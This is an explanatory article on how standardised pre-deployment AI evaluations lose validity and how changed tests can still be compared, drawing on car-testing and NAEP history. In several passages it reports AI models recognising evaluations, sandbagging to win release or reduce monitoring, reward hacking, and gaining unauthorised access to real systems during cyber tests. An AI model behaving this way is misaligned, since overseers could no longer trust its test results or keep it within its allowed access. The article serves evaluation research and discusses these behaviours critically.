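# Revising standardised pre-deployment evaluations of AI systems: checklists, versions, change control and slow institutions

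## What is a standardised pre-deployment evaluation, and which parts of it can change?

In AI safety, an evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do, to judge risk. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before release. It is standardised when testers follow the same written steps for every model, so that they can compare a new model's results with those of older ones. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run such evaluations on their most capable models. Specialist contractors and a few public institutes, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also run them.

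OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Testing "before deployment" can therefore mean testing before the developer's own staff get the model, rather than only before customers do.

### What the tests look for

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies and lists the three dangers that recur most often: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. Many policies group chemical weapons with biological ones. Some developers also consider autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other servers and earning money to keep running), mass persuasion, and deception, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Weapons and cyberattack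 are mostly problems of misuse, where a person does the harm with the model's help. Replication and deception are problems of autonomy and loss of control, where the model acts without anyone's direction.

Each danger has a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and by what steps. The threat model determines which tests are sensible. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should show the same inexperience, because a microbiology professor's prompts would test something else. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking the prompts from recordings of inexperienced people using AI systems.

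The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three methods. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score, usually automated. In red-teaming, people (sometimes programs) attack the model as an adversary would, to find flaws. In a controlled trial, one group of people works with the model and another with only, say, web search, and testers measure how much further the first group gets, a difference they call "uplift". Testers can also run a test with the model's guardrails off, to find the most the model can do, or with them on, to see whether they work.

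AISI also makes heavy use of agent evaluations, benchmarks in which the tester gives a model software tools and leaves it to work through a long task. Many of these are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model succeeds if it finds a "flag" hidden on a target computer.

Some parts of an evaluation take much longer than others. In the scheme AISI described before its name changed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Alarming results led to another one to two weeks of partly manual work, and full expert red-teaming or a human trial could take several more weeks. The automated tests are the easiest to standardise, but AISI warns against making strong claims from them alone.

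The results then have to support an argument about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three such arguments. A developer can show that the new model scores lower than a model the developer already considers safe enough to release. It can show that the new model lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much the model helps. Comparing scores is the simplest option, but it only works if the two models' scores mean the same thing.

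### Who runs them, and what hangs on the result

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026. Contractors do some of it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

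Public institutes depend largely on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is even weaker. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

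What happens after an evaluation depends mainly on the developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangers the developer tests for, the thresholds it uses, and how it will respond to the results. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each danger. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

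OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. A reassuring evaluation result carries less weight than an alarming one. AISI considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

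### Reliability, validity, comparability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test under the same conditions gives the same result. AISI has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it at all. If AISI had run only one attempt, it would probably have recorded a failure. Even with ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but a difference of one attempt does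 not justify ranking one model above the other.

Graders can be unreliable as well. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models in mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but leaves open whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A low score can also mislead. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is poor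 evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three questions: whether the procedure measures the intended property (construct validity), whether the setting resembles real use (ecological validity), and which claims the measurements can support (inference validity). Cooling Tower is a problem of construct validity, and the missing defenders are a problem of ecological validity. Repeating the test fixes neither, since a network without defenders would produce the same inflated result every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current assessments of models' abilities and tendencies "unreliable", but several of its examples, such as models reaching the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, are failures of validity in the sense above.

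Two results are comparable if they can be read on the same scale, even when they come from different models or dates. AISI's figures show how easily comparability is lost. Its report on Mythos Preview gave the model a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In AISI's later results, as summarised by dig.watch, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview therefore ranks ahead of GPT-5.5 if each model's figure comes from the report about that model, but behind it if both figures come from the later report. A slightly different selection of tasks, or a fresh set of runs, would be enough to produce the difference between the two Mythos Preview figures.

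Results also depend on the computing allowance. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as they were allowed more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt but stopped the older GPT-4o at 10 million, so their results are comparable only up to 10 million tokens. This problem is not limited to AISI. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes a finding by Chouldechova and colleagues that, in studies of attacks on guardrails, the differences researchers report between systems often come from how they measure, not from the quality of the attack.

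### Checklists, protocols and formal standards

Testers use several kinds of document to keep a procedure consistent, and people outside the field tend to confuse them. A checklist is a list of things to do or confirm. OpenAI in effect uses one to decide whether to track a danger: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new (not possible without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The list specifies what OpenAI's staff must establish but leaves the method open.

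A protocol is the set of instructions for running a test. It specifies the prompts, tools, time and compute allowed, number of attempts, and scoring. For example, a protocol might allow ten attempts of 100 million tokens each.

A formal standard is a technical document that a standards body such as ISO, CEN-CENELEC or NIST issues under its own procedures. Experts usually have to agree on it first, which takes time. It may contain a checklist, a protocol or both, and it is generally voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. OpenAI aligns its security practices with one such standard, ISO 27001 on information security, but sets its own capability thresholds.

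### The six layers

An evaluation rests on decisions that different people take, at very different speeds.

| Layer, slowest first | What it settles | Who may alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a developer must have thresholds and publish them | Legislators and regulators |
| Safety framework | Which dangers count, and what follows from a result | The developer's leadership |
| Threat models and thresholds | Who could do what harm, and how much ability is too much | The developer; an institute, for its own tests |
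| Protocol | Attempts, tools, compute, scoring rules | Whoever runs the test |
| Task set and grader | The particular tasks and how to mark them | Whoever builds the test |
| Software | How the tasks run on a machine | The engineers who maintain it |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that AISI tested on The Last Ones alongside Mythos Preview, can illustrate the layers of an evaluation. The top layer is the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance that accompanies the EU AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to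 write a new one. Neither provision prescribes a particular hacking test.

OpenAI's framework lists cybersecurity as one of three dangers that the company tracks closely. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board may reverse that decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

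Changes to the threat models need only the advisory group's approval, but the thresholds are part of the framework itself, so changing them takes the longer process. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The Last Ones is not a hardened target, so even if a model completed all 32 steps, people could still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold, and somebody would have to judge how much the result counts. AISI is not bound by OpenAI's thresholds and has worked on its own.

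AISI also decides the protocol. GPT-5.4 got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. AISI expects that a larger allowance would improve scores, so it could raise a model's result without changing the model. OpenAI's rules for its in-house tests require the best scaffolds available at the time (the software around a model that gives it tools and prompts), so testers' methods can change every few months while the wording of the rule stays the same for years.

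The task set also belongs to AISI, which can build new ranges, the testers' term for these simulated networks, when it likes. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on an existing range and a new one, for a total of 122 runs. The Last Ones is fairly simple to mark because the score is the number of steps completed. For open-ended written answers, AISI uses a language model as the grader, gives it a rubric written by domain experts, and calibrates it against human scores. Replacing that model could change the scores even if every question stayed the same.

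The lowest level is Inspect, the open-source package in which AISI writes its tests. A change at this level can affect the levels above, even if it looks like routine maintenance. For example, AISI says that another of its tools, optstop, keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. An engineer who switches it on also changes how many attempts each model gets, which the protocol is supposed to set.

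AISI already expects to move on from The Last Ones. It thinks ranges without defences will soon fail to separate the strongest models, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The new ranges will support better conclusions about well-defended targets, but Mythos Preview's average of 22 out of 32 steps on an undefended network has no obvious equivalent on a defended one.

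OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, so those two models can be compared, but Astra's new score cannot be compared with the scores of models tested only on the old set. With the old test, scores would have stayed comparable, but nobody could have interpreted Astra's perfect score. Every change that keeps a test valid risks making its scores less comparable with earlier ones, and a developer who wants to release a model because it scores below an earlier one needs scores that are both valid and comparable.

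## Why does a fixed evaluation procedure go out of date?

Even a carefully written procedure loses validity, and this can happen in at least five ways. Testers still have good reason to leave a procedure alone, because every change makes results somewhat less comparable. The right repair depends on the cause, since some faults are in the task set and others are in something more basic, such as the threat model or the threshold.

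### The list omits a threat

An evaluation finds only the harms its designers thought to look for. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list comprehensive threat modelling as one of the core assumptions behind evaluations. They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, many of which nobody can currently justify well.

The test's format often creates the gap. Many safety tests send the model one prompt and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues against relying on single prompts or on refusals. Its advice applies to tests of what a model tends to do, not to tests of specific abilities, such as AISI's simulated attacks.

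Anthropic distrusts single-prompt tests because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model can handle the first message well and go wrong by the fifth. Business Standard describes the company's example, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless by itself, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

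Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer anywhere in the conversation. For example, if a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of messages, each independently of the others, a single-prompt test would rate it 98% safe, but it would give at least one harmful answer in about 18% of ten-message conversations. A persistent attacker would probably succeed more often, because people learn from each refusal and try something else.

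Refusal rates also fail to measure the harm that refusing can cause. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a refusal test, yet it offers no support to someone in crisis and does not direct them to human help. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure and recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

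Evaluations can miss more when models use tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents work over many turns, calling tools, changing their environment and adapting to intermediate results. The model may do something harmful along the way that a test of its written answers would not record. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during testing.

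Adding such cases makes the results less reliable. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several agents introduces many more sources of variance.

The fix has to start with the threat model, which should describe a persistent attacker, and then extend to the protocol and its scoring rules. A better first version could have included gradual escalation, since swindlers used it long before chatbots existed, but it could hardly have included the misuse of tools that models did not yet have.

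### Models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them or rule out danger. A test can usually rank models until most score close to 100%, but it stops ruling out danger much earlier, roughly when the first model succeeds.

A fixed evaluation procedure goes out of date because evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, an asymmetry that Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing an attack shows that a model can do it, but when a model fails, testers know only that it did not manage the attack with the prompts, tools and budget they gave it. They can be fairly confident that a model lacks an ability when it falls far short, but much less so when it nearly succeeds.

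AISI's range The Last Ones reached this point in April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps. Until then, every model had failed to finish, which was some evidence that models could not take over even a weakly defended network by themselves. AISI could no longer draw that conclusion about the strongest models, but it could still use the average number of steps completed to tell stronger models from weaker ones.

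Public hacking benchmarks have gone out of date quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI agents had surpassed every one of them within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered them "useless". Slater sells another form of testing, so that word may be too strong, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reported that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months.

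Anthropic had the same trouble with a capability threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would cross this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

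Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case explaining the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic did not want everything to depend on a subjective judgement about the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the February announcement. The company therefore began doing something close to an affirmative case before it had concluded that its policy required one.

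The judgement became harder still over the year. Anthropic rewrote its policy later in February, and by April the threshold was AI doubling the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, reviewed internal data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

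Anthropic's November statements about the threshold are hard to use as test results. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold and called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company filed an amended prospectus saying that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole rate of progress.

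In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The factor was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model. thezvi thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold of 2. The estimate does not establish that, but it is far too imprecise to rule it out. It is also unclear how much of the speed-up AI caused. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase, though not necessarily all of it, to help from AI.

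Harder tasks postpone saturation, and a scale with no maximum may last longer. But even METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, requires tasks long enough to challenge the newest model. Harder tasks would not have been enough for Anthropic, because no set of tasks directly measures how fast a whole company does research. Anthropic had to revise the threshold and reconsider what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

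### Manufacturers fit products to the test

Car testing offers unusually good data on this problem, because drivers can measure for themselves how a car performs after it has passed.

For years the European Union measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory procedure that regulators last amended in the 1990s. Testers ran each car on rollers under controlled conditions, so the results were reproducible and comparable. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared official figures with the real consumption of about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, using 15 sources that included fuel cards, company fleets and a German website where drivers log their refuelling. Real consumption was about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017.

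Their estimates from the German website alone give a slightly smaller gap, but they show what happened to emissions:

| Year | Official average, g/km of CO2 | Estimated average on the road, g/km | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30%, but real emissions fell by only about 10%. The EU introduced mandatory targets with penalties in 2009, and from 2008 the gap between official and real emissions widened about twice as fast per year as it had before. The gap was already growing under voluntary self-regulation, so the penalties cannot be the whole explanation.

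The studies that Tietge and colleagues review attribute most of the growth in the gap to optimisation for the test and to loopholes. Tietge and colleagues reject driver behaviour and greater use of biofuels as explanations. Manufacturers, for example, submitted the figures that determined how much driving resistance the rollers simulated, and independent organisations measured higher resistance. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these figures, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in laboratory testing. Air conditioning, which testers left switched off, accounts for a smaller part. The gap also jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers designed cars to do well on the test.

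After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Manufacturers had met their 2015 target by then, and may simply have run out of loopholes.

In 2017 the EU began phasing in a better test, the WLTP, which did help. In *On the Way to "Real-World" CO2 Values*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which produced the earlier figures, found a gap of 14% for cars approved under the new test in 2018, compared with a high of around 40% under the old one. The ICCT called this result preliminary because it had little data and manufacturers had had little time to adapt. In Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge pointed to a different remedy. The United States used independent checks of cars on the road, and the gap there had grown much less.

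An American crash test similarly led manufacturers to change the bodies of their cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its width. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

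IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have earned a good rating for its performance, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger side than into the driver's side, and the door opened.

Some asymmetry is normal in cars, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. Normal variation between crashes could explain the small differences in two of the seven SUVs. But IIHS also ran an older test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and one other vehicle, and both did well. Testers in countries that drive on the left run the older test on that side, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen both sides, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Inspection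 could not have reliably replaced the extra crash tests, because two SUVs that looked symmetrical also did substantially worse on the passenger side.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side, because every car has a driver. In 2017 it added a passenger-side rating and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, Auto Connected Car's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports. Comparing these midsize cars with the SUVs doesn't reliably measure improvement, because they are different classes of car.

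Both tests needed protocol changes. For the crash test, a fixed rule of choosing the side at random before each crash might have been enough from the beginning. The European test was harder to change because car makers' legal targets depended on its results.

An AI model can become fitted to a test without anyone at the developer intending it. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a passing score because the questions are predictable, the test environment exposes the answers, or the grader rewards superficial compliance. Good results may then not carry over to real use, and testers have trouble checking whether they do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test.

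### The test was faulty from the start

Sometimes testers discover late that a procedure never measured what they thought it did, even when it was new. This was partly true of the NEDC. A 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* notes that the cycle's designers had not intended it to measure average fuel consumption.

SWE-bench Verified, a more recent example, consists of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. Coding ability matters for safety because automating AI research depends on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that frontier models had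 seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI selected problems that gave models trouble. Even so, the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole set, enough to outweigh a lead of a few points. Contamination adds to the error because a model that has memorised the official fix will pass a test that rejects a different but equally correct one, so a higher score can reflect memorisation rather than skill.

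Faults like these are easy to miss while models are weak, because weak models rarely produce the correct answers that the test wrongly rejects. In a safety evaluation, these faults are also dangerous because they make a model look less capable than it is.

Other tests have similar flaws. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym, a hacking test, but thezvi notes that not all of them are solvable, so it is unclear how far the model is from the highest possible score. Epoch AI, a research group, had to correct errors in FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. Graders can also be too generous. According to Business Standard, Anthropic points out that an AI judge can pass a harmful answer as safe just because the answer includes a warning.

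Better preparation could have prevented most of these faults. Before anyone relies on the scores, testers can have experts solve a sample of the tasks by hand and compare the grader's marks with human ones. The revision can be limited to the task set and the grader, although a developer may have to reconsider decisions based on the old results.

### Models recognise the test

AI models can come to recognise tests without anyone adding software for that purpose. Being in a laboratory does not change how an ordinary car behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests because the company had installed software that recognised the tests.

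Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be "more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic also admits that its ways of measuring it are imperfect. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. These counts are therefore better read as minimums than as estimates of how often models recognise a test.

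A model's awareness that it is being tested most undermines tests of what it tends to do. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that completes a simulated 32-step attack can do so whether or not it has recognised the simulation. But a model with a low score may have sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately performed below its ability. Anthropic considers the possibility that people could instruct a model to sandbag, or that a model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

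Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, which means revising the task set and the software around it. Anthropic has started building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It does not expect realism to be enough and intends to keep parallel arguments for safety. Monitoring models in use is an alternative, but it has a related weakness, since Anthropic thinks models may also understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

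A better fixed test would help only for a while, and keeping it fixed may make it easier for models to recognise. Once testers publish the tasks or describe them in detail, the tasks may end up in later models' training data. Keeping the tasks secret slows this down but makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Testers can instead keep replacing the tasks, but then they need to show that the new ones are as difficult as the old.

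## Can results be compared after a test has been changed?

Educational test developers routinely have to show that new tasks are as hard as the ones they replace, and they have methods for doing so. In one well-known failure, small changes to a test made it look as if American pupils had suddenly become worse readers.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what the country's children know over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds scored far lower in reading in 1986 than pupils of the same ages had in 1984, while 13-year-olds scored slightly higher. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called it "a real mystery" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Other tests showed no such fall, and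 it is hard to think of anything that would damage reading at 9 and 17 but not at 13. NAEP held the results back for months, and its 1988 report did not compare them with earlier years.

The test had changed in several ways at once, and *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had listed the changes in advance. They included a new definition of which pupils counted as a given age, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and a new set of subjects (reading, mathematics, science and computer competence). The new subjects required new booklets, so the reading questions, which had appeared alongside writing tasks in 1984, now appeared alongside mathematics, science and computer competence. Many of the reading questions were the same, but they came in a different order and after different material.

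A review panel blamed the decline on changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real, according to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). Nobody could tell from the existing data who was right, because the pupils and the test had both changed. So during its 1988 assessment, NAEP gave the 1984 version of the test to one random group of pupils and the 1986 version to another. Both groups came from the same population in the same year, so any difference between their average scores had to come from the test or from chance.

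Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. The versions did differ, and Zwick (1992) attributes the 1986 fall in part to the new order and context of the questions. But Education Week (1990) reported that a slight decline remained after the researchers had allowed for the changes, so Chall was not entirely wrong. The episode led to the advice that people who want to measure change should "not change the measure".

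AI testers can run this experiment more easily than NAEP could. They can give both versions of a test to the same model, which does not change between attempts and keeps no memory of the first, and they do not have to wait two years for new pupils.

### A frozen test beside a revised one

If NAEP had followed that advice strictly, it would still be testing what schools taught in the early 1980s. Instead, it decided to run two tests. The long-term trend test kept the same booklets and procedures from one assessment to the next, and NAEP used it to report trends going back to 1970. The content of the main test could change as the curriculum changed. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* dates the split to the aftermath of the 1986 assessment, while the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, traces it to a redesign in 1984.

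The Nation's Report Card's *What Does the NAEP Long-Term Trend Reading Assessment Measure?* presents the use of separate trend and main tests as a way both to measure progress over time and to develop new tests as priorities change. Running both is expensive, and their results can disagree. In the 1996 science assessments, boys at the 75th percentile of the main test for 13- to 14-year-olds scored 3 points above girls at the same percentile. On the trend test the difference was 11.3 points. Because the tests used different scales, Kolen divided each difference by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gave 0.13 on the main test and 0.43 on the trend test. Kolen suspects that the trend test's heavier use of multiple-choice questions was partly responsible, but says the cause is difficult to determine. The trend test had the longer record for checking whether the gap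 was closing, but it did not measure the same thing as the main test.

Kolen considered four ways to organise the two tests and thought two of them promising. The first was to measure trends with the main test alone, running the old and new versions together whenever NAEP modified it. This would need a lot of research and tight limits on the modifications. The second was to keep a separate trend test and make small updates to it occasionally, which would need less research but would mean paying for two programmes indefinitely. NAEP eventually changed the trend test too, and from 2004 each trend booklet contained only reading or only mathematics.

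AISI used an overlap of this kind when it ran seven models on both an old and a new simulated network. OpenAI used a smaller one when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Astra on its new set of software flaws. By comparing an older model's results on both sets, testers can see how much harder the new set is for that model, but they would need several such models to find out whether the difference is the same for weak and strong ones.

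A frozen test also stays useful for less time in AI than in education. Pupils' reading ability stays within roughly the same range for decades, so a booklet from 1984 can still be used to distinguish good readers from poor ones. Hacking tests become too easy for new models within months. The frozen version still works for weaker models, but their release is rarely a concern.

### How linking works

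Testers who have changed some tasks and kept others can try to convert the new scores. Linking is a statistical method for expressing results from one version of a test on the scale of another. It usually starts from an equation for the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task. The two-parameter item response model is a common choice:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and 73% when ability is one unit higher and the slope is 1.

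Testers estimate all these values together from a table of who succeeded at what. The table cannot fix the scale, because the prediction depends only on a(θ − b). The predictions stay the same if testers add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if they double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If testers calibrate two versions of a test separately, the scores are on different scales, so a score of 1.5 on one need not represent the same ability as a score of 1.5 on the other.

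Anchors solve this. An anchor can be a task that appears in both versions. Its true difficulty is the same in both, so any difference between the two estimates reflects the difference between the scales. In mean-sigma linking, testers take the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the anchors' difficulties on each scale, and look for the straight line that makes them match:

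θ_old = A·θ_new + B

A = sd(b_old) / sd(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A·mean(b_new)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the new one. The old difficulties are twice as spread out, so A = 2. The average difficulty is 0 on the old scale and 1 on the new one, so B = 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. A model that scores 1.75 on the new test therefore has an old-scale score of 2 × 1.75 − 2 = 1.5.

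A tester can check this by also converting a task. Slopes convert by division, so a new task with slope 2 and difficulty 1.5 has slope 1 and difficulty 1 on the old scale. The model's chance of success depends on 2 × (1.75 − 1.5) = 0.5 on the new scale and 1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.5 on the old scale, so it is 62% on both.

### How a bad anchor breaks the link

The calculation works only if an anchor is as difficult in the new version as in the old. NAEP's reading questions had the same wording in 1984 and 1986, but this did not keep their difficulty the same. In an AI test, the equivalent of a new booklet might be a different prompt, a smaller token budget or a software package that behaves differently after an update.

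Leaks are a more familiar threat. Suppose the hardest of the three anchors has leaked into the training data, so that it is no harder for newer models than the middle one. Its difficulty on the new scale then comes out as 1 instead of 1.5. An anchor can also become harder if an engineer breaks something in the environment.

| Hardest anchor on the new scale | A | B | A new score of 1.75 becomes |
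|---|---|---|---|
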